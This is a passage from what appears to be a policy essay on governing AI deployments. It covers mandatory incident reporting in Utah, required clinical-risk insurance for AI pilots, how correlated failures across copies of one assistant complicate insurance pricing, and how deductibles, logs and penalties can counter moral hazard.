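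Serious failures should therefore also be reported to a regulator. In Utah, companies must tell the state about a critical failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours. The AI then stops prescribing on its own, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription.

This protects patients, but it also burdens companies that report honestly, so a company may be tempted to call a severe event minor. Japanese carers who expect a scolding have a similar reason not to report a near miss. Utah addresses this by verifying the key figures itself and having independent auditors examine the AI's decisions. Reporting also takes up small deployers' time. The software could send the log automatically, but an assistant's log may contain customers' private e-mails, which someone would have to remove first.

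### Insure before deployment

Insurance for care robots was patchy in Japan, but Utah requires companies in its pilots to have insurance for clinical risks from AI, or to insure themselves, before they enrol any patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla Health from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm.

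Self-insurance is the weak point because a start-up can't pay claims from its own funds if it goes bankrupt, which the claims themselves might cause. The state could require it to set aside money for claims.

Insurers will also find these risks hard to price. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy, but Stanford Law School quotes Mello as saying that courts have not decided who is liable, mostly because no one has asked them to yet.

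Insurance is even harder to price when many customers use copies of the same assistant, because a single fault can affect them all. Suppose that 10,000 shopkeepers use the assistant, and each has a 1% chance every year of losing €1,000 through its mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing €100,000, and will rarely see more than 130. If the losses instead come from a single fault that strikes every copy once in 100 years, the average annual cost is the same, but the insurer has to pay €10 million all at once. A cautious insurer would charge more for that risk or refuse to cover it.

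Higher premiums would hurt small deployers most, since a hospital chain can afford a policy that a village clinic can't. To avoid this, the developer could buy a single policy that covers all its customers. The developer's premium would rise if its assistant kept failing. Legislators could also exempt tasks that can do little damage, such as sorting a user's own photographs.

Insurance can also make a careless maker more careless, because someone else pays for its mistakes. An insurer can counter this by requiring good logs and a working stop button, and by making the maker pay the first part of each claim. Courts can add penalties. California is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of its Unfair Competition Law, and for any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations. Such payments would encourage care only if the company couldn't pass them on to its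 insurer.
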